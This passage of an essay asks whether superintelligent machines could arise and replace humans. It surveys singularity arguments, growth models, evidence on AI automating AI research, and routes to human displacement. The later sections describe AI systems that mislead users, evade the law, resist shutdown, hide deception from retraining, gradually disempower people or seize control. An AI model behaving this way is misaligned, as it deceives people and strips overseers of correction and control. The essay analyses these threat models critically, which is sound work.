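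The outcome of that debate makes little difference to whether machines could succeed humans, because the room gives good answers either way. A machine's lack of consciousness might matter more to whether anyone should welcome the succession.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) would rule out succession. They claim that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture well enough for a computer to reproduce. Even if that is true of brains, a machine might be intelligent without modelling one, as an aircraft flies without modelling a bird. They also argued that machines would not master human language, but AI systems have since out-persuaded elite debaters in written conversation. A defender could say that mastery means more than this, but the gap they predicted between human and machine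 language ability has become much narrower.

By late 2026, machines had solved open mathematical problems and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical player. Whether evolution needed luck no longer matters for abilities that machines already have. The evolutionary argument is still useful for abilities they have not yet shown, such as carrying out a long research project without human guidance.

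### An argument from finding ourselves human

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses our existence to argue that superintelligence probably won't arise. He starts from the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats each of us as a randomly chosen conscious being. But animals vastly outnumber people, so such a being would almost certainly not be human. Pereira therefore counts amounts of experience instead of individuals, and supposes that a human mind contains far more experience than a mouse's.

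He argues that if people created one superintelligent machine, there would soon be many, and together they would have nearly all the experience there ever was. A random sample of experience would then almost certainly belong to a machine. Our experience is human, so such machines probably never come to dominate.

Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that conscious machines will one day have a million times as much experience as all humans. A random piece of experience has about a one-in-a-million chance of being human if you are right, and is almost certain to be human if you are wrong. If you treat your own experience as a random sample, the fact that it is human lowers the probability of the machine future from 99 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

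It is suspicious that so little information could overturn so much confidence. A farmer 10,000 years ago, when only a few million people were alive, could have argued in the same way that there would never be billions. Pereira's defence borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 in a later one, and anyone who holds an emerald without knowing the date should bet on the later century. That bet is sensible, but the 5,000 are certain to exist, while Pereira's argument is meant to decide whether the machines will exist.

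The argument also requires rejecting the Self-Indication Assumption, which would give a future with a million times as much experience a million times the starting weight and so cancel the update. It also requires the machines to be conscious. If they are not, they add nothing to the total amount of experience, and it is not surprising that we are human. Pereira's argument therefore counts at most against succession by conscious machines, and he says it identifies no particular obstacle to building them.

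### The missing machines

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where all the aliens were. Even slow spacecraft could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a species that set out early could have reached Earth long ago. The journey should be easier for machines than for living things. If other civilisations had often built superintelligent machines, some should have arrived or made themselves visible by now. Since none have, perhaps superintelligence is impossible or something always prevents it.

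The strength of this argument depends on how many civilisations there have been. If N others have reached our stage, and each independently had a chance p of producing machines that we would have noticed, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If there have been a thousand civilisations and p is 1 per cent for each, the chance of silence is about one in 23,000, so the silence would be strong evidence that p is smaller. If there have been no other civilisations, the chance of silence is exactly 1, and the silence is no evidence about machines. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' results are right, we may well be alone in the observable universe.

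The argument also assumes that the machines would want to spread and that we would have noticed them. Mills and colleagues report that most scientists who search for alien signals are not puzzled that they have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky.

The "Great Filter" is Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* points out that an AI that destroyed its makers would probably spread through space itself, so people who suggest that such AIs are the filter still have to explain why we don't see them.

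If the filter was an early event, such as the origin of life, the lack of any sign of alien civilizations does not count against machine successors here. Fossils of life that began independently on Mars would show that the first step is not so hard, and would make it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life found on Mars would share an ancestor with ours, so life on the two planets would count as only one origin.

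## Would improvement continue past the human level?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, since each machine could design a better one. But his argument doesn't rule out the possibility that after one improvement, the next would be smaller, slower or more expensive.

### From human-level machines to superintelligence

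In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the inference as a list of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence.

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

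His argument then runs as follows.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban.

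Chalmers supported premise 1 partly with evolution and partly with brain emulation, the simulation of a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that the premise doesn't require an ordinary computer. Even if Penrose is right that brains use physical processes no computer can imitate, engineers might build a machine that uses them too.

Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train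 for longer.

Walsh attacked this step in particular. He argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn it. People can learn to play better chess much more easily than they can learn to learn better, and learning algorithms often reach a level of performance that no amount of adjustment will improve. He pointed out in 2016 that deep learning had become good at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. That example is much weaker now, because AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them.

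Premise 3 is Good's inference. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. Such growth depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

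Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have done so. A modest difference in ability can evidently make a large difference to what someone designs. But the example comes from a young field whose basic ideas had not yet been found, so it doesn't show that the hundredth improvement to a mature technology will come as easily. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers later called proportionality the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the scholars who commented on his paper had focused on it.

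The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. The published paper defines them, but only by assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It also offers a version of the argument without that assumption. Let G be any ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as doing science. If G can keep amplifying itself, and enough extra G always brings some extra H, both will explode. So someone who thinks intelligence is many separate abilities still has to explain why none of them could amplify itself.

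The paper also lists what could go wrong.

| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of intelligence | Humans turn out to be near the maximum | Evolution is unlikely to have reached a limit so recently |
| Failure to take off | Better minds are possible, but humans can't build them | Humans can probably emulate brains and then improve on them |
| Diminishing returns | Each gain leads to a smaller one | Perhaps the most serious of these first three obstacles |
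| Weak correlation | Programming ability explodes, but other abilities don't | An open question, though enough abilities will probably rise together |
| Bad circumstances | War or a shortage of resources halts progress | Possible, though energy should last for many generations of machines |
| Lack of will | People or machines decline to build successors, or prevent others from doing so | The most likely defeater |

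Hutter agreed that lack of will was the most likely defeater, but did not think it very likely. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent AI, they agreed it would not, because a foreign power might then develop it first. Local opposition has been more effective than they might have expected, leading American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

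### A growth equation

The dispute over proportionality largely concerns one number in a simple equation:

dI/dt = c × I^p

Here I is a machine's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent p is roughly the percentage by which that speed rises when intelligence rises by 1 per cent. In the table, intelligence starts at 1, the human level, and c is 0.5 per year.

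| p | Intelligence after t years | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/4)² | 2.25 | 4 | 36 years |
| 1 | e^(t/2) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/4)² | 4 | Infinite | 3.6 years |

All three machines start out improving at the same speed. If p is below 1, intelligence keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is 1, it grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If p is above 1, the percentage rises each year, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No physical machine could become infinitely intelligent, so p would have to fall as the machine approached some limit.

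Two opposing effects determine p. More intelligent machines do more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. If doubling intelligence doubles the amount of research but makes each further improvement 1.4 times as hard, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of about 1.4, and p is about 0.5. If doubling intelligence quadruples the research instead, the speed rises by a factor of about 2.8, and p is about 1.5.

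The version of the argument with the fastest growth comes from Yudkowsky, who in 1996 imagined that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once AI systems as fast as people do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year, because the designers now think twice as fast, and later ones take six months, three months and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. This corresponds to p = 2 in the equation. But factories and experiments don't speed up just because the designers do, so the later doublings would take much longer than in Yudkowsky's scenario.

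Nobody has measured p well, partly because researchers haven't agreed on a unit for I. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Even a milder change of scale alters p. If one researcher's score for intelligence is the square of another's, a p of 0.5 on the original scale becomes 0.75 on the squared scale, and 1.5 becomes 1.25.

The history of technology doesn't answer the question either. It shows how quickly improvements become harder to find, but not how much research a more intelligent mind would do, because people did nearly all past research with much the same brains.

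### Did evolution meet diminishing returns?

Yudkowsky looked for an answer in the evolution of the human brain. Our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first.

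He recognised that someone could choose other fossils with different gaps, so he also appealed to brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat. As far as he could judge, these changed at a steady or rising rate. He added that strongly diminishing returns should have let other species catch up. For example, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simple language without grammar while our ancestors struggled to develop grammar.

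An obvious objection is that natural selection may have started to act much more strongly on brains. Once people competed mainly by outwitting one another, far more selection could have gone into each improvement, hiding the fact that improvements were getting harder. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably intensified, but used population genetics to argue that this could hide only so much. If a new mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average in a population of N, then

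chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

time to spread ≈ 2 ln(N)/s generations.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. A mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage has only a 0.2 per cent chance and takes about 26,000 generations (some 650,000 years). If the benefits of better brains had shrunk to almost nothing, human evolution would have nearly stopped.

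The calculation sets a minimum for the reproductive benefit, not for the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that a slight mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive one if people preferred the cleverest mates. Rivalry for status or food could have had the same effect. A machine trying to design a better machine gets no such extra benefit from being slightly cleverer than other machines.

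Even if he is right, the evidence covers only half of p. Natural selection doesn't become a better designer as its creatures become more intelligent, so steady progress under steady selection would suggest that improvements weren't getting harder to find, but it wouldn't show how much better an intelligent machine would be at finding them. The evolutionary record also ends with humans, and beyond the human level the same brain design might have run into the limits of nerve cells.

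Like Moravec, Yudkowsky expected engineers to have an easier time than evolution because they can plan. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely turning wheel, for example, since half a wheel is useless. He also said he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build something like *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Language models make this prediction hard to test, because a system that can prove theorems but struggles to run a shop doesn't correspond to any point in human evolution.

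### Do ideas get harder to find?

The record of human research suggests otherwise. In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system, because its discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods. But he judged that science had progressed at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists had grown enormously. He concluded that each advance makes the next one harder, and saw no reason why a self-improving machine would be different.

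In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured how much harder research had become. Chip makers had doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in other industries, including farming. Walsh reports that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted a similar "complexity brake" for research on the mind. Allen thought that the more we learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge we need to learn anything further.

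Yudkowsky replied that people have been able to use their discoveries to improve almost everything except their own brains, which they couldn't enlarge, speed up or redesign. He also blamed human institutions for much of the poor return from adding scientists. Scientists spend years in training and duplicate one another's work, and a bureaucracy decides which results get attention.

The first reply rests on a real difference between people and machines. The second is harder to assess, because we can't tell from the numbers of researchers and results whether the problem is hard or the profession is badly organised. A million copies of an AI system might also duplicate one another's work.

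Growth can speed up even as problems get harder, if the effort devoted to them grows quickly enough. According to the economist Robin Hanson, whose figures Hutter cites, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggested that machine intelligence could shorten the doubling time to months or weeks. Two earlier accelerations are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a long period of slow growth can end.

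In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) calculate whether AI research could accelerate in this way. They conclude from the available data that the feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns. In a leading forecast of this kind, Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, hundreds of millions of AI systems working as researchers complete a decade of algorithmic progress within a year.

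### Measuring the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, came closest to quantifying the feedback. They avoided the problem of units by measuring the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. On one simple measure, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

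For efficiency, p is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce better AI systems, which then help to improve the algorithms. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with the same number of human researchers and the same computing power. Studies of past progress put the first effect alone below 1, so an explosion depends on the help from AI systems. That help is strong enough if

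(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated these factors in turn.

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the effort spent on them has also roughly tripled. They therefore took the return to research to be 1.
2. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
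3. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual increase, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude model at the time of their calculation scored 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released with its first coding agent in early 2025, when any benefit was uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

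The conclusion that AI research is not yet accelerating by itself is reasonable, but it depends on uncertain estimates. Staff may well have overestimated the benefit. A separate METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list but don't use. With the same growth in effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent.

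In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who co-wrote the paper say the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the loop. They can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They also warn that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean complete automation or growth that keeps accelerating.

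### What AI systems contribute to AI research

AI companies have published figures on how much their systems contribute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that supplied short pieces of code gave way to agents that write and edit whole files.

| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | Anthropic | 80 per cent, up from less than 5 per cent before its coding agent |
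| Code added per engineer per day | Anthropic | About eight times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Choosing the better next step in AI research | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time; 2025 models did so 50 per cent of the time |
| Share of research computing spent on running coding agents | OpenAI | Rose 100-fold in six months |

The first row comes from *RSI Is the New AGI* and the others from Cunningham and colleagues. None of the figures measures how much faster AI systems improve as a result. An engineer who adds eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and the code may be longer than necessary. OpenAI's spending shows that its managers value coding agents, but the share may have started very low. The comparison of research decisions is more informative, because knowing what to try next is a large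 part of a researcher's skill. All four figures come from companies that benefit if customers and investors believe their systems are powerful.

METR ran a more independent test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, The Decoder reports. The models started from code that people had already improved many times, so the easy gains had gone.

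In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent of this kind to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly pick everything within its reach and still leave the high branches to people. In this analogy, whether the next model can reach higher matters more than how much it improves.

### Bottlenecks and delays

AI help with only part of AI development can produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each accounting for half the computing cost. If AI systems cut the cost of one process to a hundredth, the total falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process will save little more. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and think they are likely because AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

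Experiments are another bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. An AI researcher that thinks of ideas a hundred times faster still has to wait for computers to test them on. Some better algorithms may also bring their full benefit only in very large models. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add no further ability until someone built more computers.

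The loop could also speed up progress in some abilities and not in others. AI systems can practise programming and mathematics without human help because computers can check the results, but they can't practise running a business or negotiating this way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists this gap between work that computers can check and messier work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. Some researchers have tried to measure the gap by having AI systems manage a real café and shop. If it persists, there might be an explosion in programming and mathematical ability without one in general intelligence, much as Chalmers's correlation obstacle suggests.

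Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why rapid progress is poor evidence about any of this. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in ability could increase research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and release, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 30 per cent, half of the benefit survives, and further progress becomes 20 per cent harder. Then R is 15/20, or 0.75, and the effect of the gain fades over later generations. If the company improves its testing so that 80 per cent of the benefit survives, R rises to 24/20, or 1.2, and the effect grows, even though the model is no more intelligent than before.

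In this model, extra money or computing power can make progress fast while R is below 1. A loop with R above 1 can also start so slowly that nobody notices. Its pace depends on how long each generation takes. If R is 1.2 and a new model takes six months, the added gain can't grow by more than 44 per cent a year, no matter how much research happens between models.

Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of delay with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a few of the neutrons appeared late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

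Burtsev adds that several companies could form a self-amplifying loop together even if none had one alone. Suppose an industry has two companies, and each unit of progress at either one leads to 0.7 more units there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process by itself, but together they produce 1.1 units for every one. Someone who studied only one company could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

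### What forecasters expect

Forecasts about AI often seem to disagree because they concern different events. Early supporters mostly gave dates that were too early. In 1996, Yudkowsky estimated that the Singularity would arrive in 2021. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. An occupation is just a collection of tasks, so the answers should have been almost the same. Quoting either date alone gives a false impression of what these researchers believe.

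Cunningham and colleagues report two forecasts that bear more directly on whether an explosion will happen. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without human help.

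Clark's figure is compatible with the lower ones. A system might build its successor unaided and still take as long as people do, or produce only a slight improvement, so p could be below 1 even with complete automation. Progress could also triple in speed without complete automation if AI made human researchers productive enough. Neither forecast covers whether the acceleration would continue.

### Succession without an explosion

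Machines could surpass people without an explosion, because they only need to keep improving for long enough. In the growth equation, a machine with p = 0.5 still reaches 100 times the human level after 36 years. Even if p were 0, so that greater intelligence did not speed up progress, the machine would reach ten times the human level in 18 years. A smaller c would only lengthen these times.

Machines could continue to improve past the human level even if they can't improve themselves. Walsh suggests that we may have to program much of the intelligence of superhuman machines "painfully ourselves". Go programs passed the best human players after decades of work by programmers. If machines can't take over the research but people can keep making them better, succession would take longer but could still happen.

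Showing that p is below 1 is therefore not enough to show that machines will stay below us. A sceptic would have to show that improvement stops near the human level. Gains that halve with each generation do stop, but the level they reach depends on the size of the first gains. On Chalmers's figures, the machines would end up about a fifth more intelligent than when the process began. If the process began with a machine already more capable than any person, its successors would be even further above the human level, despite the shrinking gains.

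The speed still affects what people can do about it. If machines took 36 years to pull far ahead, governments could watch the change, argue about it and perhaps stop it. With p at 1.5, they would need less than four years, and more than half of the rise would come in the last five months.

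## How smarter machines might take humanity's place

Machines could surpass people in intelligence without replacing them. Humans surpassed bacteria, ants and apes long ago, and all three still exist. Apes are the most intelligent of the three but the closest to extinction, so intelligence has not been the best protection. Claim 5, that machines will displace humans as the beings that mainly decide what happens, therefore needs an explanation of how they would do so.

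### How surpassed species survive

Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or 2.5 million for each person. By contrast, the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists every non-human species of great ape as endangered or critically endangered.

| Species | Why they survive among humans | Would this protect people among more capable machines? |
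|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | They multiply fast and live almost everywhere, and people need them to digest food and keep soil fertile | Only while the machines needed people |
| Ants | They need little, and killing them all would cost far more than it gained | Perhaps, if the machines left enough land and energy alone |
| Gorillas | Governments and charities protect some of their forests | Only if the machines, or whoever controlled them, cared about people |

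People would be most like gorillas, because they breed slowly and need land and energy that machines could also use. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that gorillas and tigers are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends entirely on us. A gorilla in a well-guarded reserve may live comfortably, but people decide where the reserve ends. If machines had that kind of control over humans, they would have taken humanity's place even though humans survived.

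Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out two weaknesses in the comparison between humans' power over other apes and machines' possible power over humans. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can influence the machines they build. If gorillas had designed the first humans, for example, they might have made humans care strongly about forests.

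People protect gorillas partly because they feel for them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that a superintelligence would lack such feelings unless developers put far more effort and knowledge into creating them. Language models do learn from writing full of concern for people and animals, but nobody knows whether that concern would still guide a much more powerful system.

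Writers have proposed four main routes to succession: competition among AI systems, a gradual loss of human influence, a seizure of control, and the transformation of humans into machines. These routes can combine. For example, if companies hand their decisions to AI systems to keep up with rivals, a system could seize control more easily.

### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. Selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out.

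- Variation: individuals differ.
- Retention: each generation resembles the one before.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three, because companies use different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever works.

Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system only to avoid getting caught breaking it. Competition favours the less restricted system, as Vinge had argued, so other companies will copy it. Systems that mislead their users or are hard to switch off could spread for similar reasons. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it helps the system spread at people's expense, even if the system doesn't intend this. As these systems take over more decisions, including how to design their successors, people lose control.

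Even a small advantage can allow deceptive systems to spread. If they start as 1 per cent of the total and leave 10 per cent more copies than honest ones in each generation, they reach half the total after about 48 generations. With a new generation every month, that would take four years.

However, this example assumes that every copy of a deceptive system is also deceptive. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis of his argument, doesn't assume this. It gives the change in the average of a trait, z, from one generation to the next:

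Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the effect of any difference between a system and its copies. AI developers can make the second term large because they deliberately change each new version.

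Suppose half of all systems are deceptive and leave 10 per cent more copies than honest ones. Selection alone would raise the deceptive share to 52.4 per cent. But if retraining then makes one in twenty deceptive copies honest, the share falls to 49.8 per cent.

Lewontin's three conditions therefore don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks's argument also requires competition to shape AI systems more strongly than developers' corrections do. As evidence, he points out that developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. People could inspect the rules that the chess computer Deep Blue followed, but developers only partly understand what today's systems have learned. Developers may be less willing to accept deception, which their customers would dislike, but they can only correct the deception they detect. Retraining might therefore favour the systems that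 hide it best.

Laws can also change which systems spread. If breaking the law raises a company's profits by 5 per cent but costs it 6 per cent in expected fines, law-abiding systems have the advantage. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on, though it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

### Gradual loss of influence

Machines might succeed humans even if none of them were selfish or disobedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. If machines did that work, people would lose much of their influence.

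In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If machines replaced workers, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. Any company that insisted on human decisions would risk losing business to faster rivals. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine might soon have, so society would depend on machines even sooner.

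Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that angers too many of them may fall. A government with automated police and an income from taxing AI companies would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and are often less responsive to their citizens. Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but machines could keep spreading it.

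Trying to fix one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would ease the economic problem, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. Either would count as succession if machines came to make the important decisions.

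Institutions may outlast the conditions that created them for longer than the argument implies. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. Pensioners have considerable political power even though most neither work nor fight. But the workers and soldiers in their countries are still human, and are often their children.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes the decline worse and leave out the conflict and organised resistance it would provoke. That is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which explains how resistance could fail but not how strong it would be.

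### What an hour of human work would be worth

Some economists answer fears about jobs with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can have useful work to do. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who is better than an apprentice at every task, including winding yarn. The master still leaves the winding to the apprentice, because doing it would take time away from weaving.

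Suppose 10 cents of computing can do an hour of a person's work equally well. The person may still find a job, but no employer has a reason to pay more than 10 cents an hour. Someone who worked ten hours a day would earn a dollar a day. Comparative advantage explains who should do which task, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover food. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that about 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

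The example depends on four assumptions.

1. Customers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work.
2. Employers can buy as much computing as they want at that price.
3. The law lets them replace people.
4. The work doesn't become more valuable when a person and a machine do it together.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith disputes the second assumption, arguing that people could keep well-paid jobs because computing power will be scarce. If the number of computers is limited and each can earn $100 an hour designing drugs, using one for bookkeeping means giving up $100 of drug design, so a human bookkeeper could charge almost that much. But drug companies would then bid the price of computing up from 10 cents to about $100. The price can stay at 10 cents only if there are so many computers that another hour of computing is worth no more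 than that anywhere. Smith and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how far the supply of computing can grow. As *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* notes, Smith makes an exception for a world in which people and machines compete for a scarce resource such as energy.

Smith also observes that new tasks for people have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. This is good evidence about machines that each do a few tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that could also learn the new tasks.

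Other replies reject the first assumption. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, identifies one thing that may stay scarce as the "relational sector", or work where customers pay partly for the human relationship. People may always prefer human athletes and companions. But no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares them to the jobs of horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

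Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article published by Epoch AI, uses a standard model of the economy to show what could raise or lower wages. Output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

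If machines can replace people in every job, building more of them has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose a 1% increase in labor raises output by 0.6%, and a 1% increase in capital raises it by 0.3%. Increasing both by 1% then raises output by less than 1%, because output also depends on land, which nobody can make more of.

| Change | New wage as a share of the old |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much labour | 40% |
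| Ten times as much labour and capital | 79% |
| Ten times as much labour and capital, with technology 50 per cent better | 119% |

Wages can therefore rise for as long as technology improves fast enough. Barnett thinks this could happen for many years, but not forever, because physics limits how productive an economy can become. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because workers starved and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. With machines as substitutes, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett's personal guess, which is not a result of the model, is that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

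People who owned the machines could be rich without working, so low wages alone would not amount to succession. But their ownership would be only as secure as the courts and police that enforced it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those institutions would also have less and less reason to serve people.

### Seizure of control

A machine might instead take power on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue roughly as follows.

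1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so a system can end up with goals that nobody chose.
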